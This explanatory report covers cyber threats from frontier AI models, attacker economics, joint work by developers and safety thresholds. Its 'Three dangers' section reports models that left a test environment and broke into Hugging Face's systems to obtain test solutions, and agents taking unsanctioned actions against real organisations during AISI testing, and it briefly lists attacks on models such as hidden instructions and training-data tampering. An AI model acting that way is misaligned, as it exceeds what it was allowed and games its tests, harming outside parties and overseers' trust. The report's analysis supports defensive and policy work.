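# Cyber threats from frontier AI models and how developers work together against them

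## What frontier AI changes in cyberattack and defence

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build them to write software, answer questions and do long office tasks, but the strongest models of 2026 can also find flaws in widely used programs, write code to exploit them, and move through a simulated company network. Security teams use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The large Western developers list advanced cyber threats among the severe risks they have to manage. They do part of that work together because an attacker blocked by one company can switch to another company's model.

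### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose the programmer of a cinema's ticket-booking program never considered that a customer might type a negative number. If a customer orders minus two tickets, the program pays them the price of two. The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that an attacker uses to gain from the flaw, such as a short script that places these orders all night. While the firm that makes the program doesn't know about the flaw, the vulnerability is a zero-day, and no patch exists. The patch would be a line of code that rejects any number below one.

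Publishing the patch does not end the danger, because every cinema still has to install it, and anyone who reads the patch closely can work out what was wrong. The glossary to *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, explains that a zero-day becomes a known or "n-day" vulnerability once the vendor issues a fix, and that attackers then look for systems whose owners have not updated. By the time the assessment was published, the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days.

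Real flaws can lie unnoticed for far longer than that. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a code library that nearly every major video service relies on. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, and human reviewers and automated tests missed it until an Anthropic model found it in 2026. The researchers thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate tasks, and a model may be good at only one of them.

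### How an intrusion unfolds

Breaking into an organisation's network usually takes several steps, which security specialists call a kill chain. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) reduces it to four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. An intruder scouts, gets in, spreads, and then steals or damages something.

Scouting means collecting information the target exposes, such as staff profiles on social media, the make of its network equipment and the programs that face the internet. The intruder may get in through a software flaw, but the NCSC also counts misused features and human error as vulnerabilities, and an email that persuades an employee to open an attachment is often enough. From the first machine, the intruder tries to reach others, ideally by taking over an administrator's account, which can give access to many at once. What happens next depends on the intruder's aim.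 A spy copies documents, a thief redirects payments, and a saboteur wipes machines. More capable intruders also remove their traces or leave themselves a way back in.

A defender can stop an attack by blocking any necessary step, so help from an AI model matters most where attackers used to fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from the developers' industry body, therefore advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack and concentrate their safeguards there. For example, a criminal gang that already gets in with stolen passwords gains little from better phishing emails, but it might gain a great deal from a tool that does the slow work of spreading through the network.

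### Who attacks, and what holds them back

NCSC analysts sort attackers by intent, skill and resources. The lowest group, novices, consists of opportunistic criminals, hackers-for-hire of modest ability, and hacktivists, who attack for political reasons. They lack skill and run tools others have written, which often work because many organisations neglect basic precautions.

Organised criminal groups, less wealthy state teams and companies that sell intrusion to governments have the skill to carry out attacks but are short of labour and money. Each victim takes hours of work, so they choose victims who are worth the effort. The best state teams can afford tools made for a single purpose, including zero-day exploits, which already sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds in 2016. But even these teams have a limited number of experts, and a secret tool loses much of its value once discovered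 because, as the NCSC noted, others may be reusing it within days.

AI eases these constraints unevenly. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and woke to a complete, working exploit. However, they were professional engineers using a model that was not available to the public, and a true novice would also have to choose a target, get in and avoid detection. Automation also reduces the labour each attack takes, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that small water, energy, health and local government operators may no longer be safe merely because they were not worth a skilled attacker's time.

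The effect on state teams is harder to judge. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers' safety frameworks focus mostly on how AI could help low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. It adds that these groups may get less immediate value from AI but could do the greatest harm.

Weaker attackers' capabilities also depend on which models they can get. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest large gains in frontier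 models. If they do, controls on closed models will give defenders months of extra time rather than years.

### Why a coding model becomes a hacking model

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber abilities, and that these emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, but it is consistent with how similar repairing software is to attacking it. To repair a program, an engineer has to understand the code's assumptions, notice where one fails, and write something that demonstrates the failure. Finding a vulnerability involves much the same steps, and an exploit is itself software.

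A language model by itself only produces text. To act autonomously, it has to be made into an agent, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on its own. Software runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, and the model then chooses its next step. In Anthropic's tests, the agent read a program's source code, guessed at a possible flaw, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it could report a flaw or conclude that there was none. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. That is a small sum compared with what zero-days sold for in 2016, although buyers at those prices generally want flaws that let them do more than crash a machine.

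Accounts differ on how sudden the change was. Anthropic's researchers call it a watershed. In one experiment, they asked models to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that have since been patched. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Meserole argues that the new models fit a long trend. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software engineering, Opus 4.6 and its rivals scored around 80 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 93 per cent. That is not far above the 87 per cent that researchers had forecast a year earlier for the start of 2026.

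Steady progress in coding can look like a leap in hacking, because an attack can take many steps and a model has to complete all of them. If a task has *n* steps and a model completes each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *pⁿ*. For a task of twenty steps, a model that is 80 per cent reliable at each will finish about once in 87 attempts, while one that is 95 per cent reliable will finish more than one time in three. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only an illustration. But a developer who waits for the first successful attack may have little warning left.

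### The same ability in two pairs of hands

Specialists call such an ability dual-use. A hospital's security team and an extortionist may ask a model the same question about the same program. The difference is who owns the system and what the person intends to do next, and the request may reveal neither. A model trained to refuse all such questions would also refuse the people who repair software.

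Frontier AI helps defenders with more than finding flaws. Meserole lists sorting through large numbers of security alerts, drafting and testing patches, and rewriting old programs in languages that rule out common kinds of error. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint effort with the NCSC, also covers hardening systems and detecting threats.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more may change over time. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more eventually, and they cite the history of fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge amounts of random input until it crashes. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and to some extent they did, but fuzzers also became a standard defensive tool. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer finds a crash and leaves the difficult work of exploitation to a human expert, whereas the newest models can do both.

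Defenders also have advantages. They can examine their own code before releasing it, and a developer can give them early access to a model, as Anthropic did with selected partners in Project Glasswing. But a fix doesn't protect organisations until they install it. The Record reported that in May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI tools expose long-hidden flaws. The agency had already judged that there was only a remote chance of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. In the short term, a well-staffed bank may become safer while a small water company that updates its machines twice a year becomes easier to attack.

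### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is misuse, where a person directs a model to help with an attack. Developers try to counter this with refusals, account monitoring and limits on access, and most of their joint work concerns it.

People can also attack the model or the company that built it. Some hide instructions in a document that the model will read, tamper with its training data, or look for wording that gets past its safeguards. Others copy its abilities through adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" without permission. Meserole points out that the student gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. An attack on a developer can therefore lead to later misuse by people who never used the original model.

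The remaining danger is a model that attacks someone without being asked to. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left their test environment during an internal test of cyber ability and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did so to obtain the test's solutions. OpenAI had asked the models to attack something, but not Hugging Face. Fourteen months earlier the NCSC had judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027.

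AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed another case, in which agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that investigators counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They believed that no real-world harm had resulted. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the rate of about 8 per cent of runs is weak evidence of how the models behave for customers. But developers cannot rely only on screening users for bad intent, because the users in this case were the testers.

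### Who does the work

Developers train the models, test them, decide who may use them and watch for abuse. Four developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta later brought it to six members. The FMF's *Our mission* lists its tasks as identifying good practice, advancing research and helping information to circulate. Its members have also had an agreement to share information about threats since March 2025. The members fund the FMF through fees and their representatives sit on its board, so it can coordinate the companies but is badly placed to police them. The makers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are not members.

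The UK and US governments have their own testers. The UK set up AISI in 2023 to give officials a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Developers share information with CAISI voluntarily. In 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

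Much of the burden falls on software maintainers, who have no part in building AI. They may be a vendor's engineers or volunteers on an open-source project, and they have to patch the flaws reported to them. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had human experts check the most severe findings before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with reports.

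## Judging whether cyber threats deserve priority

Cyberattack is one of several severe risks from AI models. AISI also studies what models can do in chemistry and biology, and Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyber. People who test for one danger have less time for the others, so someone has to decide which comes first. The argument for putting cyber first has five premises: models have already shown the abilities, attackers exist and have motives, an attack needs no laboratory or rare materials, one attack can reach many victims, and many essential services have weak defences. Biological misuse, in which a person uses a model to help make or spread a pathogen, is a useful comparison because only some of these premises apply to it.

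### Five premises, with biology for comparison

The evidence of cyber ability is unusually direct, because a tester can point an agent at real software and see whether it breaks in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Irregular, a security lab that works with the large developers, reported that OpenAI's model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none of the hardest class. A biological test cannot go as far, since no responsible developer would turn a model's advice into a live pathogen. There is also reason to expect cyber abilities early. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) that the field is entirely digital, with a tight feedback loop between training a model and applying it. A computer can check whether an exploit worked within seconds, without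 the wait for something to grow that slows biological experiments.

Large numbers of people already carry out cyberattacks, many of them for money. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ransoms of $4.4 million from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. State-linked groups have other motives, and several already use AI agents in their operations. A pathogen is much harder to profit from, because a gang cannot call off an epidemic once the victim has paid. A contagious disease may also spread back to the country that released it. Fewer people want to cause an epidemic, though one competent group would be enough to start one.

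The equipment an attacker needs differs just as much. Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a cyberattack needs only a laptop, whereas a new bioweapon requires access to a laboratory and a radiological weapon requires radioactive material. A person with perfect written instructions may still fail in the laboratory. Governments can also restrict pathogens and specialised equipment far more easily than laptops.

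Biological threats look at least as dangerous as cyber threats in scale. In 2017 WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine), hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Its makers collected only about $250,000 in ransom, according to Murphy and Stone. A contagious pathogen also spreads by itself, but it kills people directly. WannaCry stopped encrypting files once a researcher activated its kill switch, which is not an option in an epidemic.

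Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey of businesses' defences, in which only 32 per cent had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Large companies do not always do better. In 2017 the American credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a warning but missed one old web application, and intruders took records on about 148 million people. Internal auditors had criticised the company's patching years before. But defences against a new disease are also weak, and even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed quickly, took most of a year.

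By these comparisons, cyber attacks are likelier and will come sooner, but the worst biological attack would do more harm. A risk that is a hundred times less likely deserves as much effort if it would be a hundred times worse, so the comparisons do not justify moving people away from work on biological threats. They are still a good reason to start on cyber early and work on it continuously, because the attacks are frequent and a developer can learn from each one.

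### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money has a simple sum to do. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt ends in payment, *V* the size of the payment and *C* the cost of the attempt. On average the attack pays when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose a gang is considering a manufacturer that would pay $2.5 million and a small water utility that would pay $75,000. SC Media mentions both sums in its account of an extortionist who used Anthropic's coding agent to reason about ransoms, where the model might have chosen the lower sum if the victim was a church. The other numbers are invented. Each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of payment and costs $20,000 in skilled labour, or $2,000 if an AI agent does most of the work.

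| | Manufacturer | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if the attack succeeds | $2,500,000 | $75,000 |
| Average income per attempt | $250,000 | $7,500 |
| Average profit at a cost of $20,000 | $230,000 | –$12,500 |
| Average profit at a cost of $2,000 | $248,000 | $5,500 |

The manufacturer was already worth attacking, and cheaper labour adds only about 8 per cent to the gang's profit. Attacking the utility used to lose money but is now profitable, as it would be at any cost below $7,500. The agent does not have to be as good as the people it replaces. Even with a 3 per cent chance of success, the average income from the utility would be $2,250, which still covers the cost.

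The shortage of skilled attackers also used to protect small organisations. A crew that could attack a manufacturer this week had no reason to spend the week on a small utility, even if attacking the utility would be profitable. Murphy and Stone argue that the supply of trained people has limited the number of attacks, since there have always been plenty of vulnerable organisations. A gang with a capable AI agent can run more copies of it instead of finding more trained people.

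Attackers incur some costs before they attack any particular victim. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with ten million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. If forty utilities run the same obscure control program, the attacks in the example earn $220,000. That would not cover $300,000 of expert work on a flaw, but it would cover $20,000 of computing for a model to do that work. Carlini and colleagues add that a model's mistakes matter little in such attacks, because if a tenth of the attempts fail, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the income.

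How far costs have fallen is less certain. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI agents in a joint study by the security company Wiz and Irregular completed offensive challenges for under $50 in model costs, while human researchers would have cost close to $100,000. However, the agents had clear targets in controlled scenarios, and an extortionist also has to choose victims, negotiate and launder the proceeds.

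Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, reaches a much higher figure in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He used AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which fully compromised a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Pricing each attempt at $2,500 to $12,500, he got roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. Hutchins argues that a criminal could hire several people for that. Yet a $75,000 ransom would cover the lower figure if one compromised victim in nine paid, and the higher one if a little over half did. The estimate is also based on a model from April 2026. In Irregular's tests of complete attack workflows, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time, about twice as often as OpenAI's previous model. However, the simulated network had no defenders, so the estimate is too low for a well-run company.

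Fear of arrest also deters attackers. Murphy and Stone expect this fear to weaken, because investigators identify attackers partly by their coding habits, reused tools and working hours, all of which an AI agent can obscure. Lohn is less sure. In *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a CSET policy brief, Lohn expects investigators to keep relying mostly on intercepted communications, motive and who owns the infrastructure used.

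A utility could make these attacks less profitable. If two-factor authentication cut the chance of success from 10 per cent to 2, the attacker's average income would fall to $1,500 by the same calculation, and the attack would lose money again. Reliable offline backups would lower the ransom a victim is willing to pay. Neither measure deters a state that wants to shut off the water in a crisis, because it isn't seeking a ransom.

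### The warnings of June and August 2026

Intelligence agencies and companies have both treated cyber threats from frontier AI as a priority. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued a joint appeal to business leaders. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

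The agencies advise reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet, patching faster, dealing with unsupported software, tightening access and rehearsing for incidents. They concede that none of this is new, but they want responsibility for cyber risk to move to boards and executives, who control budgets and can accept an hour's downtime for a patch. They published no figures or test results to support the forecast, so readers have to trust them on the timing.

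The companies followed with an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, on 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its full technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. The letter warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale* (Riley, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the signatories, along with security vendors, banks and card networks. TechInformed later put the number of signatories at about 150.

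The letter asks every organisation to treat cyber defence with the urgency of a live incident, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and find other ways to protect systems it cannot patch without interrupting essential services. It asks security vendors to test their products against frontier models and give hands-on help to operators of critical infrastructure. It asks governments to pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, and to widen the trusted access schemes that give vetted defenders stronger models. It asks frontier developers to provide model access, training and "significant funding", and to make AI agents traceable.

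None of the letter's requests comes with a deadline, a sum of money or a binding duty. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) made the same criticism on the day the letter came out. A small utility can learn from the letter that it ought to get help, but not who will provide it, by when, or who will pay. The letter suggests measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, but it gives no starting figures or targets, so nobody will be able to show in a year that the signatories fell short. A text that more than a hundred companies will sign, many of them competitors, is bound to be vague, and this one is better evidence that they agree about the danger than that they will spend money to address it.

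### Commercial motives

Many of the signatories sell what the letter recommends. MalwareTech accuses the security industry of exaggerating AI attacks to sell AI defences, and gives PromptLock as an example. News sites and vendors discussed PromptLock for weeks as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack.

AI developers face a similar charge. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview "very much a PR play". A month later, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* on the same site, Schneier added that the model was expensive to run and that Anthropic, which seemed to lack the resources for a general release, was presenting a restriction it could not avoid as a virtue. Fortune (2026)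 reported in April that other analysts saw marketing in these limited releases, although most agreed that the models' abilities were serious.

Schneier agrees about the abilities too. The security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. That weakens Anthropic's claim to have something unique, but it means the general threat is worse, because controls on one company's model protect less. Aisle has its own product to sell, but parties with different interests have reached similar conclusions, which better answers the charge of self-interest. The Five Eyes agencies sell no models, and US agencies warned on 18 August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare attacks on a type of Siemens industrial controller. Riley notes that the advisory named water utilities among the sectors concerned. Government agencies have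 budgets to defend too, but a reader who discounts every interested party will have few experts left. It makes more sense to discount claims that outsiders cannot check, such as the forecast of months.

### A jump or a trend

Meserole's testimony cites earlier discoveries, as well as the forecast of coding scores, as evidence of a steady trend. An AI agent found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite during a US government competition in 2024. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the leading models of spring 2025, and that summer Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Meserole concludes that the models of 2026 should not have surprised anyone.

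AISI's measurements suggest faster change. The institute estimates a model's cyber time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier projections. The horizon would grow about 2.8 times a year at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second.

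Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Scores on Meserole's coding test cannot exceed 100 per cent, so progress near the top looks small. For example, Mythos Preview's 13-point gain cut the share of failed tasks by roughly two thirds. The time horizon has no upper limit, but it depends on estimates of how long a human would need for tasks that few people have done.

Steady doubling in AI models' cyber abilities is enough to justify giving the threat priority, even without a sudden jump, and Meserole says plainly that the threat is real. Whether there was a jump matters more for planning, because developers and utilities have a chance to prepare for the next model before it arrives if abilities follow a trend.

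### Whether the basics are enough

Another objection is that AI models, though capable, don't change what defenders should do. Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, points out that in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes, without any AI. Criminals can buy malware, phishing campaigns and access to company networks as ready-made services, and Hutchins thinks these are cheaper and better than what they could build with a model. He thinks most criminals are not adopting generative AI because they are already succeeding without it.

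Hutchins also uses the security company CrowdStrike's figures on breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine or account to another machine or a more powerful account. It averaged 29 minutes in 2025, but it had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If a company needs 30 minutes to contain an intruder, an AI system that raises the alarm instantly won't stop the average intruder from spreading first. The company would gain more from removing the stored administrator passwords that let the intruder spread.

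Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, and Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC told Axios (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026) that most firms don't need the most advanced models. Venables recommends cheaper models for finding bugs, and Adamski recommends better control of identities and known vulnerabilities. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* adds that AI-written attack code often contains errors that unskilled criminals miss, and that moderately skilled attackers gain the most.

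Much of this is right, and the Five Eyes agencies' list consists of basics. But the table above shows how Hutchins's observation and the warnings can both be true. A gang that lives off manufacturers gains 8 per cent from automation and has little reason to change its habits. The utility becomes a target for a gang that could not have made money from it before, and that gang will not appear in figures on today's successful criminals until it has started. Hutchins's evidence on adoption comes largely from personal experience of criminal operations, and the claim is only that most criminals are not adopting AI yet.

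Basic security may also now require faster patching. Riley cites a CrowdStrike finding that in the first half of 2026 attackers began using 88 per cent of newly published demonstration exploits within 48 hours. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so the figure deserves some caution, but even a much lower one would be a problem for companies that allow themselves two weeks to install a patch. Faster patching will protect most of these companies more than access to the strongest model would.

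### Which side gains

Lohn considers the question of whether AI will favour attack or defence too broad to answer. If AI made all cyber work cheaper, defenders might gain most, since they spend far more than attackers. Attackers might instead use their savings to attack more often. If that led to more stolen data but shorter interruptions to hospitals and power grids, people would disagree about which side had won.

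Murphy and Stone describe a more definite result from a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. When both sides invest little, additional investment by both helps the attacker, and when both invest heavily, it helps the defender. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *x*. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × *x* × (1 – *x*). If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has nine to use on average. At 50 per cent the number rises to 25, and at 95 per cent it falls to about five. AI that improves both sides equally could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

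This assumes that the program stays the same and that the defender keeps up. Murphy and Stone object that many organisations will not keep up. If attackers find 95 per cent of the flaws while a neglected utility still finds and fixes only 10 per cent, about 86 per cent of the flaws remain open to attack. The long-run balance between well-funded opponents matters little for such organisations.

Several writers still expect defenders to end up with the advantage. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI is good at detection but poor at deception, which attackers depend on. *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the think tank CNAS (2025), finds that AI has historically helped defenders but warns that more autonomous models could reverse this. Schneier expects defence to win eventually, after a more dangerous period, partly because in April 2026 Schneier thought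 it was easier for an AI to find a flaw and fix it than to find and exploit it. In May, however, Schneier thought exploiting flaws seemed easier than fixing them.

The forecast also depends on the kind of system. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that defence should do well in phones, browsers and large internet services, because their makers can patch them easily. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to update, so they may face a few years of constant hacks before they catch up. An eventual advantage for defenders is therefore no reason to give cyber threats a lower priority now, since essential services depend on much of the equipment that will be slowest to improve.

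Lohn's brief treats the outcome as something people can influence. Attackers can tolerate a tool that often fails, while a defender's faulty patch may cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so Lohn wants developers to reward reliability over novelty. Lohn also recommends funding ways to patch systems without shutting them down, and designing systems that slow suspicious connections or require human approval before anyone can delete critical files. These delays hinder an automated attacker more than they hinder staff. For essential services, Lohn also suggests the older safeguard of keeping manual controls and people who know how to use them.

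## Setting the thresholds that trigger safeguards

Once a developer treats cyberattack as a priority, it has to decide which of its models need stronger protection. Developers usually do this by setting thresholds, levels defined in advance at which they must add tests or safeguards. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, allowed the company to release a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the company had added the required safeguards. Setting these rules early helps because a team with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to judge the model safe.

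### From an attack to a threshold

Setting a threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to cause severe harm, and how. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to begin with the worst plausible outcomes. They can identify these from past disasters, such as the Morris worm of 1988 or the NotPetya malware of 2017, or through workshops with security specialists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. WannaCry, which caused losses of just over $4 billion, would fall short by a factor of about fifty. OpenAI deliberately set the bar high so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves smaller harms to its other safety measures.

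OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be severe, there must be a plausible way for the model to lead to it, and the relevant capability must be measurable. The harm must also be new, meaning that the same attacker could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or irreparable.

Suppose a developer chooses this outcome: criminals shut down water treatment across a region for several weeks. The criminals have to find utilities that run the same control program, enter their office networks, cross into the control systems through a flaw nobody knows about, and stop the plants in a way that staff cannot quickly undo. Let the chances of success at these steps be 90, 50, 2 and 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a real team would have to make similar estimates. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

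0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0045,

or about once in 220 attempts. A model that made entry to the office networks certain would only double that. A model that raised the chance of finding and using the unknown flaw from 2 to 50 per cent would multiply it by 25, to about one attempt in nine. The flaw is the bottleneck, so the threshold should describe the ability that removes it: the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in fully updated control software without expert help. Testers can then give the model such software on an isolated network and see.

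The right threshold depends on assumptions that the developer should write down. For example, if gangs begin to buy software flaws from specialists, the bottleneck moves to a different step and the threshold no longer covers it. A model may also gain the ability between two rounds of tests, so a threshold needs a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin, measured in the scale of training, but the company dropped it in 2024 because nobody could say with confidence how large it should be.

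### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold triggers safeguards based on how many calculations went into training a model. It is the easiest kind of threshold to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger. OpenAI noted in its framework that advances in reasoning had produced new abilities with less training than before.

A risk threshold sets the greatest harm or likelihood of harm that a developer will accept, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. It measures what people care about, but nobody can estimate such a chance reliably. With an outcome threshold, the developer describes a specific disaster and assesses how much the model would help an attacker cause it. The link to real harm is clear, but a realistic scenario is hard to write and harder to test.

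Most companies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these indicate risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds them in nine companies' policies. METR includes Meta among the nine, while the Forum classes Meta's thresholds as outcome-based, so the categories can overlap. The Forum also suggests combining methods, using compute to choose which models to examine more closely and comparing them with an older model to see whether anything important has changed.

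Capability thresholds don't reflect who has access to a model. If one company offers a model to fifty vetted banks and another lets anyone download an equally capable model, both cross the same threshold, although the second is far more dangerous.

### What the six companies wrote

The Forum's report of 13 February 2026 sets out its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January. In shortened form they are:

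| Company | Whom the model helps | What it makes possible | How well protected the target is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled attacker | Finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | High-impact attacks that add expected harm at severe scale | Not stated |
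| Meta | Not stated; the first two abilities are automated | Taking over a company-sized network; exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can patch; fraud on a large scale | Best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login |
| Microsoft, High | A low-to-medium skilled attacker | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled attacker, or a well-resourced expert | Exploiting major vulnerabilities; for the expert, novel strategies | Hardened, in the expert's case |
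| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Automating whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody need guide the model | Zero-day exploits for many critical systems, or whole attacks by novel strategies | Hardened |

The Forum sees a consensus that a model is dangerous if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can carry out a complete attack by itself. The second criterion is easy to find in the table. Developers agree less on the first than the Forum suggests, since only Microsoft names a low-skilled attacker. Amazon assumes an attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work, who can correct a model's mistakes where a novice would get stuck. A model could therefore cross Amazon's threshold well before it was useful to a novice.

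The companies also differ on how hardened the target must be. Meta gives examples, while OpenAI uses the terms "reasonably hardened" and "hardened" without defining the difference. The Forum acknowledges little agreement on what counts as best practice. Most businesses in the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite lacked two-factor authentication, so a model might break into many real companies and still not meet Meta's first threshold.

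All but Google DeepMind mention finding new vulnerabilities. That used to be a clear marker, but AI agents have been finding such flaws since 2024, so the thresholds now depend mostly on the qualifiers "high-value", "critical" and "many hardened".

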